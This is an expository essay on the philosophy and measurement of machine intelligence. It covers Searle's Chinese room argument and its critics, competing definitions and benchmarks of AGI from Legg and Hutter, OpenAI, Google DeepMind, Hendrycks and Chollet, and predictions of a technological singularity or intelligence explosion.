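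Critics still ask what would entitle us to say that visitors from another planet understand, if they talk as well as we do but share none of our biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it may be risky to wait for a brain scan or a post-mortem. Searle could say that we would reasonably assume the visitors had minds, as we would with the robot, until we found that a program explained their behaviour. That reply depends entirely on his claim that running a program is not enough for understanding.

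The other reply, the "many mansions" reply from Berkeley, grants that computers as we know them may lack whatever is essential to a mind, but predicts that engineers will eventually build devices that have it, and that those devices will be artificial intelligence. Searle objected that this made strong AI trivial, by turning a precise thesis about computation into the claim that whatever artificially produces a mind will produce a mind. He didn't object to the prediction itself. He is right about the thesis, but an engineer who wants to build a thinking machine, and doesn't mind how it works, can accept everything Searle says and keep trying to build one.

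### The exchange with the Churchlands

In January 1990, *Scientific American* published an article by Searle alongside a response by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Searle now presented his argument as three "axioms" and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor is sufficient for it.
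4. So programs neither constitute minds nor are sufficient for them.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third axiom. The man in the room has all the syntax but still doesn't know what the symbols mean.

In *Could a machine think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) reply that this axiom is almost the same as the conclusion. Classical AI researchers, who wrote programs to manipulate symbols by rules, worked on the hypothesis that the right arrangement of symbols and rules, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce a mind. To assume that syntax can't be sufficient for semantics is to assume that this hypothesis is false.

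The Churchlands compare Searle's argument to an imagined objection to Maxwell's theory of light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room, which according to the theory produces electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. He is wrong because his hand is too slow by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the waves it produces are too long and too weak for human eyes to detect. The Churchlands think Searle makes the same sort of mistake when he looks at the Chinese room, sees no understanding and concludes that no system of that kind could have any.

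Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. But they deny that he can derive a general principle about symbols from this, particularly when we know so little about what meaning is.

Searle answered that the comparison with light fails. Maxwell's theory explains light by the physical effects of electromagnetic radiation, whereas symbols have no physical effects to discover. Their only power as symbols is to bring about the next step in the program. He added that the meaning of symbols isn't fixed by the symbols themselves. A bored man in the room could treat them as chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window could read them as stock market predictions. He considered the third axiom a logical truth.

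The chess example is convincing for marks on paper, but less so for a machine that interacts with the world. If a robot produces a certain symbol whenever there is a hamburger in front of it, and then reaches for the hamburger, we have some reason to read the symbol as "hamburger" and not as a bishop's move. Several theories of meaning rely on such causal connections. These theories may be false, but they don't seem self-contradictory, as they would be if Searle's axiom were a logical truth.

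His remark about physical effects has a similar problem. A program on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical machine in which one event causes another. Chalmers makes the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake.

Searle anticipated this kind of answer with a dilemma. If we mean the abstract program, it has no physical effects. If we mean the hardware, it has physical effects, but we have abandoned strong AI, which holds that the hardware doesn't matter. But the dilemma leaves out Chalmers's view that what matters is the causal organisation the program gives the hardware.

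The magnet also raises the question of speed. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Searle has slowed the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding. Dennett holds that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that reacts too slowly can't look after itself. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett, and he seems right, since the argument is about understanding, not speed. Meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would give us no evidence about whether we understand our own languages.

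#### The Chinese gym

Like Searle, the Churchlands doubted that classical AI would produce a thinking machine, but their reason was that it failed at tasks that brains do easily. They had more hope for networks modelled on the brain, in which many simple units work at the same time. Since these networks don't apply rules to symbols, the Churchlands thought that Searle's argument didn't apply to them, even if it worked against classical AI.

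Searle responded by imagining a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one unit in the network. None of them understands Chinese. He also pointed out that one machine working step by step can carry out any computation a parallel network can, so the man in the original room could do the whole gym's work alone.

Churchland and Churchland thought it irrelevant that none of the men understood Chinese, since no neuron in a person's brain understands English either. They also thought that one gym was too small for the simulation. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 1,000 connections each. With one person for each neuron and one for each connection, the simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did build it and modelled it faithfully on a brain, the Churchlands would assume by default that it could think,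 though very slowly.

Copeland finds a logical error in Searle's argument about networks. Searle himself says that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. By the same reasoning, a man simulating a network might not understand Chinese even if the network does. Searle can answer that the man and the network compute the same thing, so this objection doesn't help those who think only the computation matters, though it does help the Churchlands, who think that how a system arrives at its answers matters too.

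### What Searle concedes

At the end of his 1980 paper, Searle says that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines. He says a man-made machine could think too if we gave it a nervous system sufficiently like ours, and that one with a different chemistry might also think. He even accepts that a digital computer can think, because anything we can correctly describe as running a program counts as a digital computer, and our brains fit that description.

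Searle denied only that something could think *solely* because it was running the right program. In 1990 he explained that this narrow question mattered because believers in strong AI say that computers with the right programs must be thinking, not just that they might be. In their view, there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. Searle allowed that there was no compelling logical reason why his computers couldn't give off consciousness as they gave off heat and humming noises, but he considered the idea scientifically out of the question.

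In 2002, Herbert Simon, whose symbol system hypothesis Searle had attacked, and Stuart Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program which passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis that we can program a computer to satisfy the ordinary criteria for understanding, and claimed that existing programs did so. Part of their evidence was that programs could learn to associate words with the things they refer to, as detected by sensors. Whether their position contradicts Searle's depends on whether satisfying these criteria amounts to understanding or is only evidence of it.

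Searle also set no limit on what computers can do. He assumed from the start that the program's answers were so good that no native speaker could fault them. This separates him from his Berkeley colleague Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that programs would perform badly because they lacked the unspoken background knowledge people bring to a situation. A good enough program could prove Dreyfus wrong but not Searle, who had already granted that such a program might exist.

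Robert Damper complained in 2001 that a program able to pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far beyond the technology of the day that it was science fiction. Progress in AI has weakened that complaint, but it has not made Searle's conclusion any less likely. Someone can accept Searle's whole argument and still, without contradiction, expect machines to outperform people at every task, including conversation in Chinese.

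### Weak AI

For the purposes of his paper, Searle had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. In 1990 he compared computer models of the mind to models of the weather, the economy and molecular biology.

Suppose a psychologist thinks that people follow stories by using scripts like Schank's. She can write a program that uses such scripts to answer questions about stories, compare its answers with people's, and revise her theory where they differ. The program can help her even if it understands nothing, just as a computer model of a storm can help a forecaster even though it produces no rain.

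Whether a system fits weak AI doesn't depend on how many tasks it can perform. A researcher might build a model of the entire human mind, able to attempt anything a person can, and use it purely as a research tool. That would fit weak AI, even though the system would be as general as we are. A program that only plays chess is narrow whether or not anyone learns about the mind from it.

As Searle defined it in 1980, weak AI is the view that computers are excellent research tools. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes it differently, as the view that computers merely simulate thought and that their understanding is only "as-if". Searle did conclude this about computers that do no more than run programs, but if it had been part of his definition, he would have assumed what he set out to prove when he accepted weak AI at the beginning of the paper. Someone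 who believes in strong AI can also agree that computers are excellent research tools. She disagrees with Searle because she thinks that, with the right program, they are more than tools.

### Biological naturalism

Searle still had to explain what he has when he reads English but lacks when he handles Chinese symbols. He thought a program couldn't provide it, and that, as far as we know, he has it because he is an organism with a certain biological structure, which under the right conditions can cause perception, understanding and learning. He compared intentionality to lactation and photosynthesis, which also depend on particular chemical processes. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. He later called this position "biological naturalism".

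In 1990 Searle added to his argument the axiom that brains cause minds. From this he inferred that anything else capable of causing minds must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Such a system needn't resemble a brain in other ways, just as an aeroplane needs enough lift to get off the ground but doesn't need feathers. Searle himself called an earlier version of the inference trivial. The inference doesn't specify which features of the brain matter, so it can't by itself rule out silicon.

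Searle also claimed that believers in strong AI were dualists without realising it. They don't believe in souls, but they separate the mind from the brain by holding that the mind is a program and that what it runs on makes no difference. Some of his critics accused him of dualism in return, because he insisted on describing the mind from the first-person point of view. He replied that processes in the brain cause conscious states, which are themselves features of the brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sympathetic reader could say that he was trying to combine dualism with the theory that mental states are brain states, and an unsympathetic one that he was wavering between them.

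Searle based his account of meaning on a distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. The word "rain" on a page is about rain only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's belief that it is raining is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it. He held that the symbols in a computer have only the derived kind, which comes from programmers and users. Dennett denied that there is any other kind. He thought we ascribe beliefs to people, as we do to animals and machines, because it helps us predict what they will do.

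Searle later tied intrinsic intentionality to consciousness, holding that a state with real meaning must be at least potentially conscious. This makes it harder for a computer to count as having such states. Someone who thinks understanding is possible without felt experience might accept that a computer feels nothing and still maintain that it understands Chinese. The 1980 argument gives no direct reason to reject that view.

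Searle's comparison with milk may also assume too much. Milk is a substance, so a machine that doesn't produce it hasn't lactated, but an artificial heart really pumps blood, and a person with artificial legs really walks. Chalmers suggests that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing depends only on how its parts are organised. Whether a computer could understand then depends on whether understanding is more like producing milk or more like pumping blood. Searle's examples of milk, fires and rainstorms don't help us decide, because a believer in strong AI would agree with him about all of them.

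The philosopher Margaret Boden argues that psychologists care about the brain's biochemistry only because it carries information. Pinker likewise attributes the brain's special powers to the pattern of connections between neurons. He mentions a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think, because our heads are full of meat. The story is a fair warning against trusting our intuitions about which materials could think, but it doesn't show that every material could.

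The argument also raises the question of why understanding evolved. Natural selection depends on what animals do, so if water pipes could in principle behave just as a person does without understanding anything, understanding seems to give a creature no advantage. Searle's defenders can reasonably reply that evolution uses whatever materials are available, and that understanding may be how brains produce intelligent behaviour even if something else could produce it another way. Hearts are similarly useful to animals, although a mechanical pump could also move the blood.

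The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that neuroscience might support one side. Functionalism would gain support if consciousness depends on how information flows through networks of neurons, and Searle's view would if it depends on biology at a lower level. Some studies of anaesthesia suggest that people lose consciousness when the flow of information across the cortex breaks down. But that would show only that a living brain needs this flow to be conscious, not that the same flow would be enough in something that wasn't alive.

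Anil Seth, who defends a version of biological naturalism today, points out that neurons metabolise as well as send signals. This partly fills the gap in Searle's account, because metabolism is something that neurons do and chips don't. We would still need a reason to think that metabolism contributes to the mind and doesn't just keep the cells alive. Searle demanded that a theory of the mind explain what distinguishes minds from livers, and biological naturalists have to meet the same demand, because liver cells metabolise too.

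## Artificial general intelligence as a level of ability

Most definitions of AGI concern only what a system can do, so defining it doesn't require settling the dispute over the Chinese room. These definitions still vary widely. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives a common one, in which AGI is technology that can match people at most tasks. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much more demanding one, which requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest people.

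To test whether a machine fits such phrases, we have to choose the tasks, the people we compare it with, and a rule for combining its results on different tasks. People argue less about the rule, but it often determines whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence.

### Universal intelligence

An IQ score shows where someone stands relative to other people. Such a ranking would suit machines badly, because some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others and the population of machines keeps changing. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) therefore looked for an absolute measure of an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without using people as the standard.

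In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds each time with an action. In one example game, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form. They use rewards because the tester, like an animal trainer, may have no way to explain the goal.

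The agent's score in an environment is the total reward it can expect there, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which the total can never exceed 1. They then add up the agent's scores in all computable environments, giving more weight to the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the agent's score in it. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

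Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others gets a total of 0.25. A generalist that scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.028, or about 0.253. The generalist scores slightly higher overall, although it scores only half as much as the specialist in the simplest environment.

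A specialist in the most complex environment would get only 1/32, or about 0.03. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is closer to this case. It could only play chess, which has little weight in the sum because it is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue below a crude learning program that keeps a table of how well its actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. They remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

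Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer the simpler pattern to do better on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

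*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weights do seem to settle in advance how well a preference for simplicity works. We might want to leave that open, since it depends on what the world is like. Small differences in the weights can also change the ranking. If the simplest of the three environments had a complexity of 1 instead of 2, the specialist would win by 0.5 to about 0.38. Complexity depends partly on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable language, but in this example one bit is enough to reverse the ranking.

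Nobody can calculate K in general. To know that a program is the shortest that does a given job, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Finding a program that does the job shows only that the complexity is no greater than that program's length. A real test could also cover only a finite sample of the infinitely many environments.

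Legg and Hutter accept this, because they were offering a definition and not a test. They compare their definition to that of a random sequence. If we defined "random" as passing a certain set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal and then improve the tests. Similarly, developers could build a system to pass any fixed test of AGI, even if it could do little else.

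The formula places no limits on what goes on inside the agent, so a high score doesn't require a mind or any resemblance to people. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might score lower than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly. Legg and Hutter mark no point on the scale at which AGI begins.

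### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers work that people pay for, but doesn't specify whether a system must outperform typical workers or the best ones. A system could meet the definition without having a mind. Because the definition requires autonomy, a brilliant system that needed a person to direct every step would not qualify.

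Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be used to measure progress, but they doubt that it covers everything we mean by intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, although they can affect the economy indirectly, for instance when a creative person writes a book that sells. Morris and colleagues also object that a machine produces economic value only once it is in use. A system might be able to do an accountant's work but produce no such value because the law forbids firms to use it. The charter's wording doesn't clearly exclude such a system, since it could outperform accountants in a trial before any firm employed it.

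"Most" is unclear too, because counting occupations, hours worked or wages paid might each give a different answer. The answer also depends on whether we count physical work such as building and nursing. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI probably did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

Falling prices could also keep moving the standard further away as machines improve. If machines do a job very cheaply, people may spend much less on it, and it then makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. The remaining valuable work would tend to be whatever machines still do badly. Fixing the list of jobs and their values at some date would avoid this problem.

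Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a narrower economic test for what he called "artificial capable intelligence". The test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 over several months. Morris and colleagues welcome the emphasis on a complex, real-world task, but they worry about the risks of a system that aims only at profit. An AI could also pass a single trial by luck, since reckless speculators sometimes make a fortune.

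### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, set exact thresholds for the three levels of their grid between Emerging (roughly an unskilled person) and Superhuman. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th. They have since renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional". A general system has a given rating if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some.

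The percentiles are based only on people who have the relevant skill. On a test of written English, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare the system with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds. If the tasks include drafting contracts, reading X-rays and translating from Finnish, the system has to match the median lawyer, radiologist and translator. No single person could do that, so a Competent AGI might be more broadly skilled than any human.

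In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that depend on getting facts right. They therefore classed them as Level 1, "Emerging AGI", and said that no public system had reached Competent AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports the same rating for systems from around 2024.

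The label "Emerging AGI" is easy to misread as meaning that AGI has arrived. Morris and colleagues thought that the Competent level best matched many existing definitions, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter corresponded to the Exceptional level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI because generality matters most. Morris and colleagues answered that a system also has to perform well.

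We can't yet use the grid to classify a system definitively, because Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what share of them is enough. They expect the share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people also perform unevenly and we still call them generally intelligent. Elsewhere they say we can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These remarks are hard to reconcile unless the failures have to be numerous or important.

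*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the institution that wrote it, Google DeepMind. The company builds some of the systems that the grid would rate, so it has an interest in the result.

Unlike OpenAI's charter, the grid doesn't make autonomy a condition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from people doing everything themselves to a fully autonomous agent. They point out that we might build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. A highly capable system that worked only under close supervision could therefore be an AGI on their definition but not on OpenAI's.

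### Why consciousness is left out

Morris and colleagues considered nine earlier ideas of what AGI might be, including Searle's strong AI. They set strong AI aside because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious, which would make consciousness an impractical requirement. The first of their six principles is that a definition should concern capabilities, not the processes behind them, so a system could be an AGI without thinking or understanding as people do. They agree with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and they consider what it can do easier to measure and more important for judging its effects.

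Morris and colleagues' argument is about measurement, so it gives no reason to think that an AGI would lack a mind. They allow that research into how models work inside may provide ways of measuring processes, which future definitions could use. Their argument is also compatible with the view that some abilities require consciousness. If some do, any machine with those abilities would be conscious, and we could still test for the abilities directly.

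Morris and colleagues require some abilities that sound like signs of a mind, such as metacognition, which covers learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. They also suggest testing "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. But testers would judge these abilities by behaviour too. They might ask a system how confident it is in each answer and compare that with how often it is right. Searle could accept a perfect result and still deny that the system knew anything about itself.

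Earlier definitions separated ability less clearly from what underlies it. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, the first person known to have used the term, described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. A 2007 book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. That phrase could mean having accurate information about one's own abilities, which a test could check, or being aware of oneself.

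More recent work usually distinguishes AGI from strong AI. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey, calls AGI "fundamentally different from Strong AI". It uses "strong AI" for the goal of building machines with real mental states and subjective experiences, which is a looser sense than Searle's. The survey describes practical AGI as solving problems that require control of movement as well as reasoning. Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills, although they think such skills would make a system more general.

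### A score out of 100

In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI and a set of tests for it. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The tests are based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad groups according to how people perform on many mental tests. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains from an earlier list of sixteen broad abilities and built their own ten domains from the rest.

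Each domain is worth 10 points. The group scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
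| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of memory storage check whether a system retains new information. A tester might ask for the name of someone the system met yesterday, the ending of a novel draft it read yesterday or an address mentioned earlier in the day. A language model has trouble with this because an ordinary conversation doesn't change the numbers set in training. The model can't recall what a user told it in an earlier conversation unless other software puts the information back into the prompt.

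GPT-5 lost 43 points, including 10 for memory storage, the most in any domain. With full marks for storage, it would still have scored only 67. It lost 7 points for speed and 6 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision. Its retrieval score was low mostly because it hallucinated, meaning that it stated false things as if it remembered them. GPT-4 scored nothing for reasoning, vision or hearing, and as tested it could not see or hear at all. Gains in vision and hearing made up a third of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

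No domain can contribute more than 10 points, so a system can't make up for a poor memory by being superhuman at mathematics. A system could still score 90 despite a serious gap, such as having no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, and other weights would have given other totals. A score of 57 per cent therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57 per cent of people's jobs, or that researchers had done 57 per cent of the work of building AGI.

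In August 2026 the project's website still listed only these two scores, which are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 and don't show how later models would perform.

Morris and colleagues had already pointed out that tests of human abilities may not measure the same thing in a computer. A person who can define many difficult words has usually read a lot and can discuss it, so a vocabulary test is also evidence of wider abilities. A machine might define every word correctly without having those abilities. Legg and Hutter mention that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic tasks that are trivial for computers.

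### Cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, another Google DeepMind group that includes Legg and Morris, argue that existing tests do not cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They include the test by Hendrycks and colleagues in this criticism. Their March 2026 framework also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

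Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it. Like Morris and colleagues, they are concerned with what a system can accomplish, not how, so they don't require it to have a mind.

One proposal is to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large sample of people. The sample should represent adults with at least a secondary education. The test questions should be private, so that systems can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent body should check the results. For each faculty, the testers would then work out what percentage of people the system beats.

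Burnell and colleagues keep the results for the ten faculties separate in a "cognitive profile" instead of adding them up. A system that falls below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

Many people would fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties, since half the sample would do so in the first alone. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would beat the median in every one. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but a system that beat the median in all ten would still be more consistently capable than most individuals.

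In another respect, the comparison is easier than the one Morris and colleagues use. A representative sample of adults contains few lawyers, so a system could beat most of the people in it at legal reasoning and still be worse than the median lawyer.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with invented systems and don't score any real ones. They say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, because the model inside may be hard to isolate and people will use it with those tools. They admit that, oddly, this makes the intelligence we attribute to a model depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

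### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* in 2019 that being good at a task is not the same as being intelligent. Developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task if they build in enough knowledge or supply enough practice. Deep Blue's skill at chess tells us a lot about the engineers at IBM and little about how Deep Blue would cope with a new game. Chollet therefore wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his measure works like this for each task:

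efficiency = difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is roughly how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. The full measure averages the results over a range of tasks and also depends on the level of skill the system reaches.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game equally well. The game's difficulty is 20 units for both, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience to learn the game and the other needs 1,990. Dividing difficulty by the sum of knowledge and experience gives efficiencies of 20 ÷ 20 = 1 and 20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.01. A tester who only watched them play afterwards would rate them the same.

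Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate his measure exactly, just as with Legg and Hutter's. He also created a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and the idea of an object. Chollet used people as the reference point because he thought every intelligence, including ours, is general only over some range of tasks. His measure doesn't require a system to have a mind either.

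Others also make learning part of AGI. In 2015 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, rather than being specialised for particular ones. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential, because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. Chollet's measure is stricter because it also counts how much knowledge and practice the system needs.

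For many purposes, it hardly matters how much training a system needed to learn a skill. A customer who wants a chess opponent has no reason to care how many practice games it played. Efficient learning matters much more when examples are scarce, as with a new disease that doctors have seen in only forty patients.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical office system does almost every kind of desk work better than 99 per cent of the people who do it for a living. It works fast and without supervision, and it sees and hears well. Its developers trained it on decades of records from each profession. But it retains nothing from one day to the next, and it can take on a new kind of work only after they retrain it on millions of examples.

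If "economically valuable work" means desk work, this system is an AGI by OpenAI's definition. If physical jobs count as well, we would have to decide how to measure "most". On the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, it might get full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage, for a total of 90, and so fail to match a well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues would find significant weaknesses in memory and learning. It would score poorly on Chollet's measure because it needs so much experience to learn anything.

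The grid gives no clear answer. The system reaches the 99th percentile on most tasks, which suggests Exceptional AGI, but Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks of a general system and leave open whether any such task is required. Legg and Hutter's formula would assign the system a number, but nobody could calculate it, and there is no pass mark to compare it with. All these results would be the same whether or not the system was conscious.

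Suppose the developers add a program that saves notes every evening and gives the relevant ones back to the system the next day. The system could then tell a user what was on yesterday's shopping list. Burnell and colleagues would count the program as part of the system, so the system's memory results could rise above the human median. It would still need millions of examples to learn a new kind of work, so its score on Chollet's measure would hardly change.

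## The singularity and the intelligence explosion

The singularity is a prediction about what would happen after somebody built an AGI, which definitions of AGI leave open. The term refers to a historical change, like the Industrial Revolution, rather than a machine that an engineer could build. Since the 1950s, writers have given different accounts of which events the prediction covers, what would cause them and how fast they would come.

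### Four predictions

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches 0. In his 1958 obituary *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with von Neumann about how technology was speeding up and changing human life. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In that sentence, Ulam gives no cause beyond the acceleration itself and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

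In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described what could cause a singularity, though he called it an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

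By Good's definition, the machine is a better designer than we are. An explosion requires the next machine to be much better than the first and to come soon, and the definition doesn't guarantee either.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" for this kind of event in a 1983 article. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He was most interested in the limits of prediction, and argued that our models of the world would fail after that point.

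Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers, large computer networks or enhanced humans. Links between humans and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He thought human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable, but *The Coming Technological Singularity* compares us to people who set off an avalanche and have some freedom to choose how it starts.

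The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his version of the singularity on trends. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of it helps to build the next. He predicted human-level AI (which he calls "strong AI", in a different sense from Searle's) by about 2030 and the singularity by 2045. Exponential growth has the same doubling time throughout, so the curve itself doesn't single out 2045 or any other year. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to far exceed the combined power of all human brains by then.

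### Where the predictions conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted these ideas into three schools and distinguished a core claim from a strong claim in each:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil |
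| Event horizon | Minds more intelligent than ours will make the future far stranger than new gadgets would | We can predict nothing about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Greater intelligence helps to produce still greater intelligence | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until physics sets a limit | Good, Yudkowsky |

The three core claims are compatible, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends today's trend in computer power to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. If the strong event horizon claim is true, nobody can make such a prediction. She also assumes that progress will continue at its old pace, whereas the strong intelligence explosion claim implies that it will become much faster once machines do the research.

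The strong event horizon claim seems overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves would have to play chess at its level. But a weak player who can't predict the moves can still predict that Deep Blue will beat her. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated a similar idea with Vinge, that we could no more understand posthumans than an insect could understand human society. Unlike insects, though, we can work out that any intelligence will need energy and can't send a message faster than light.

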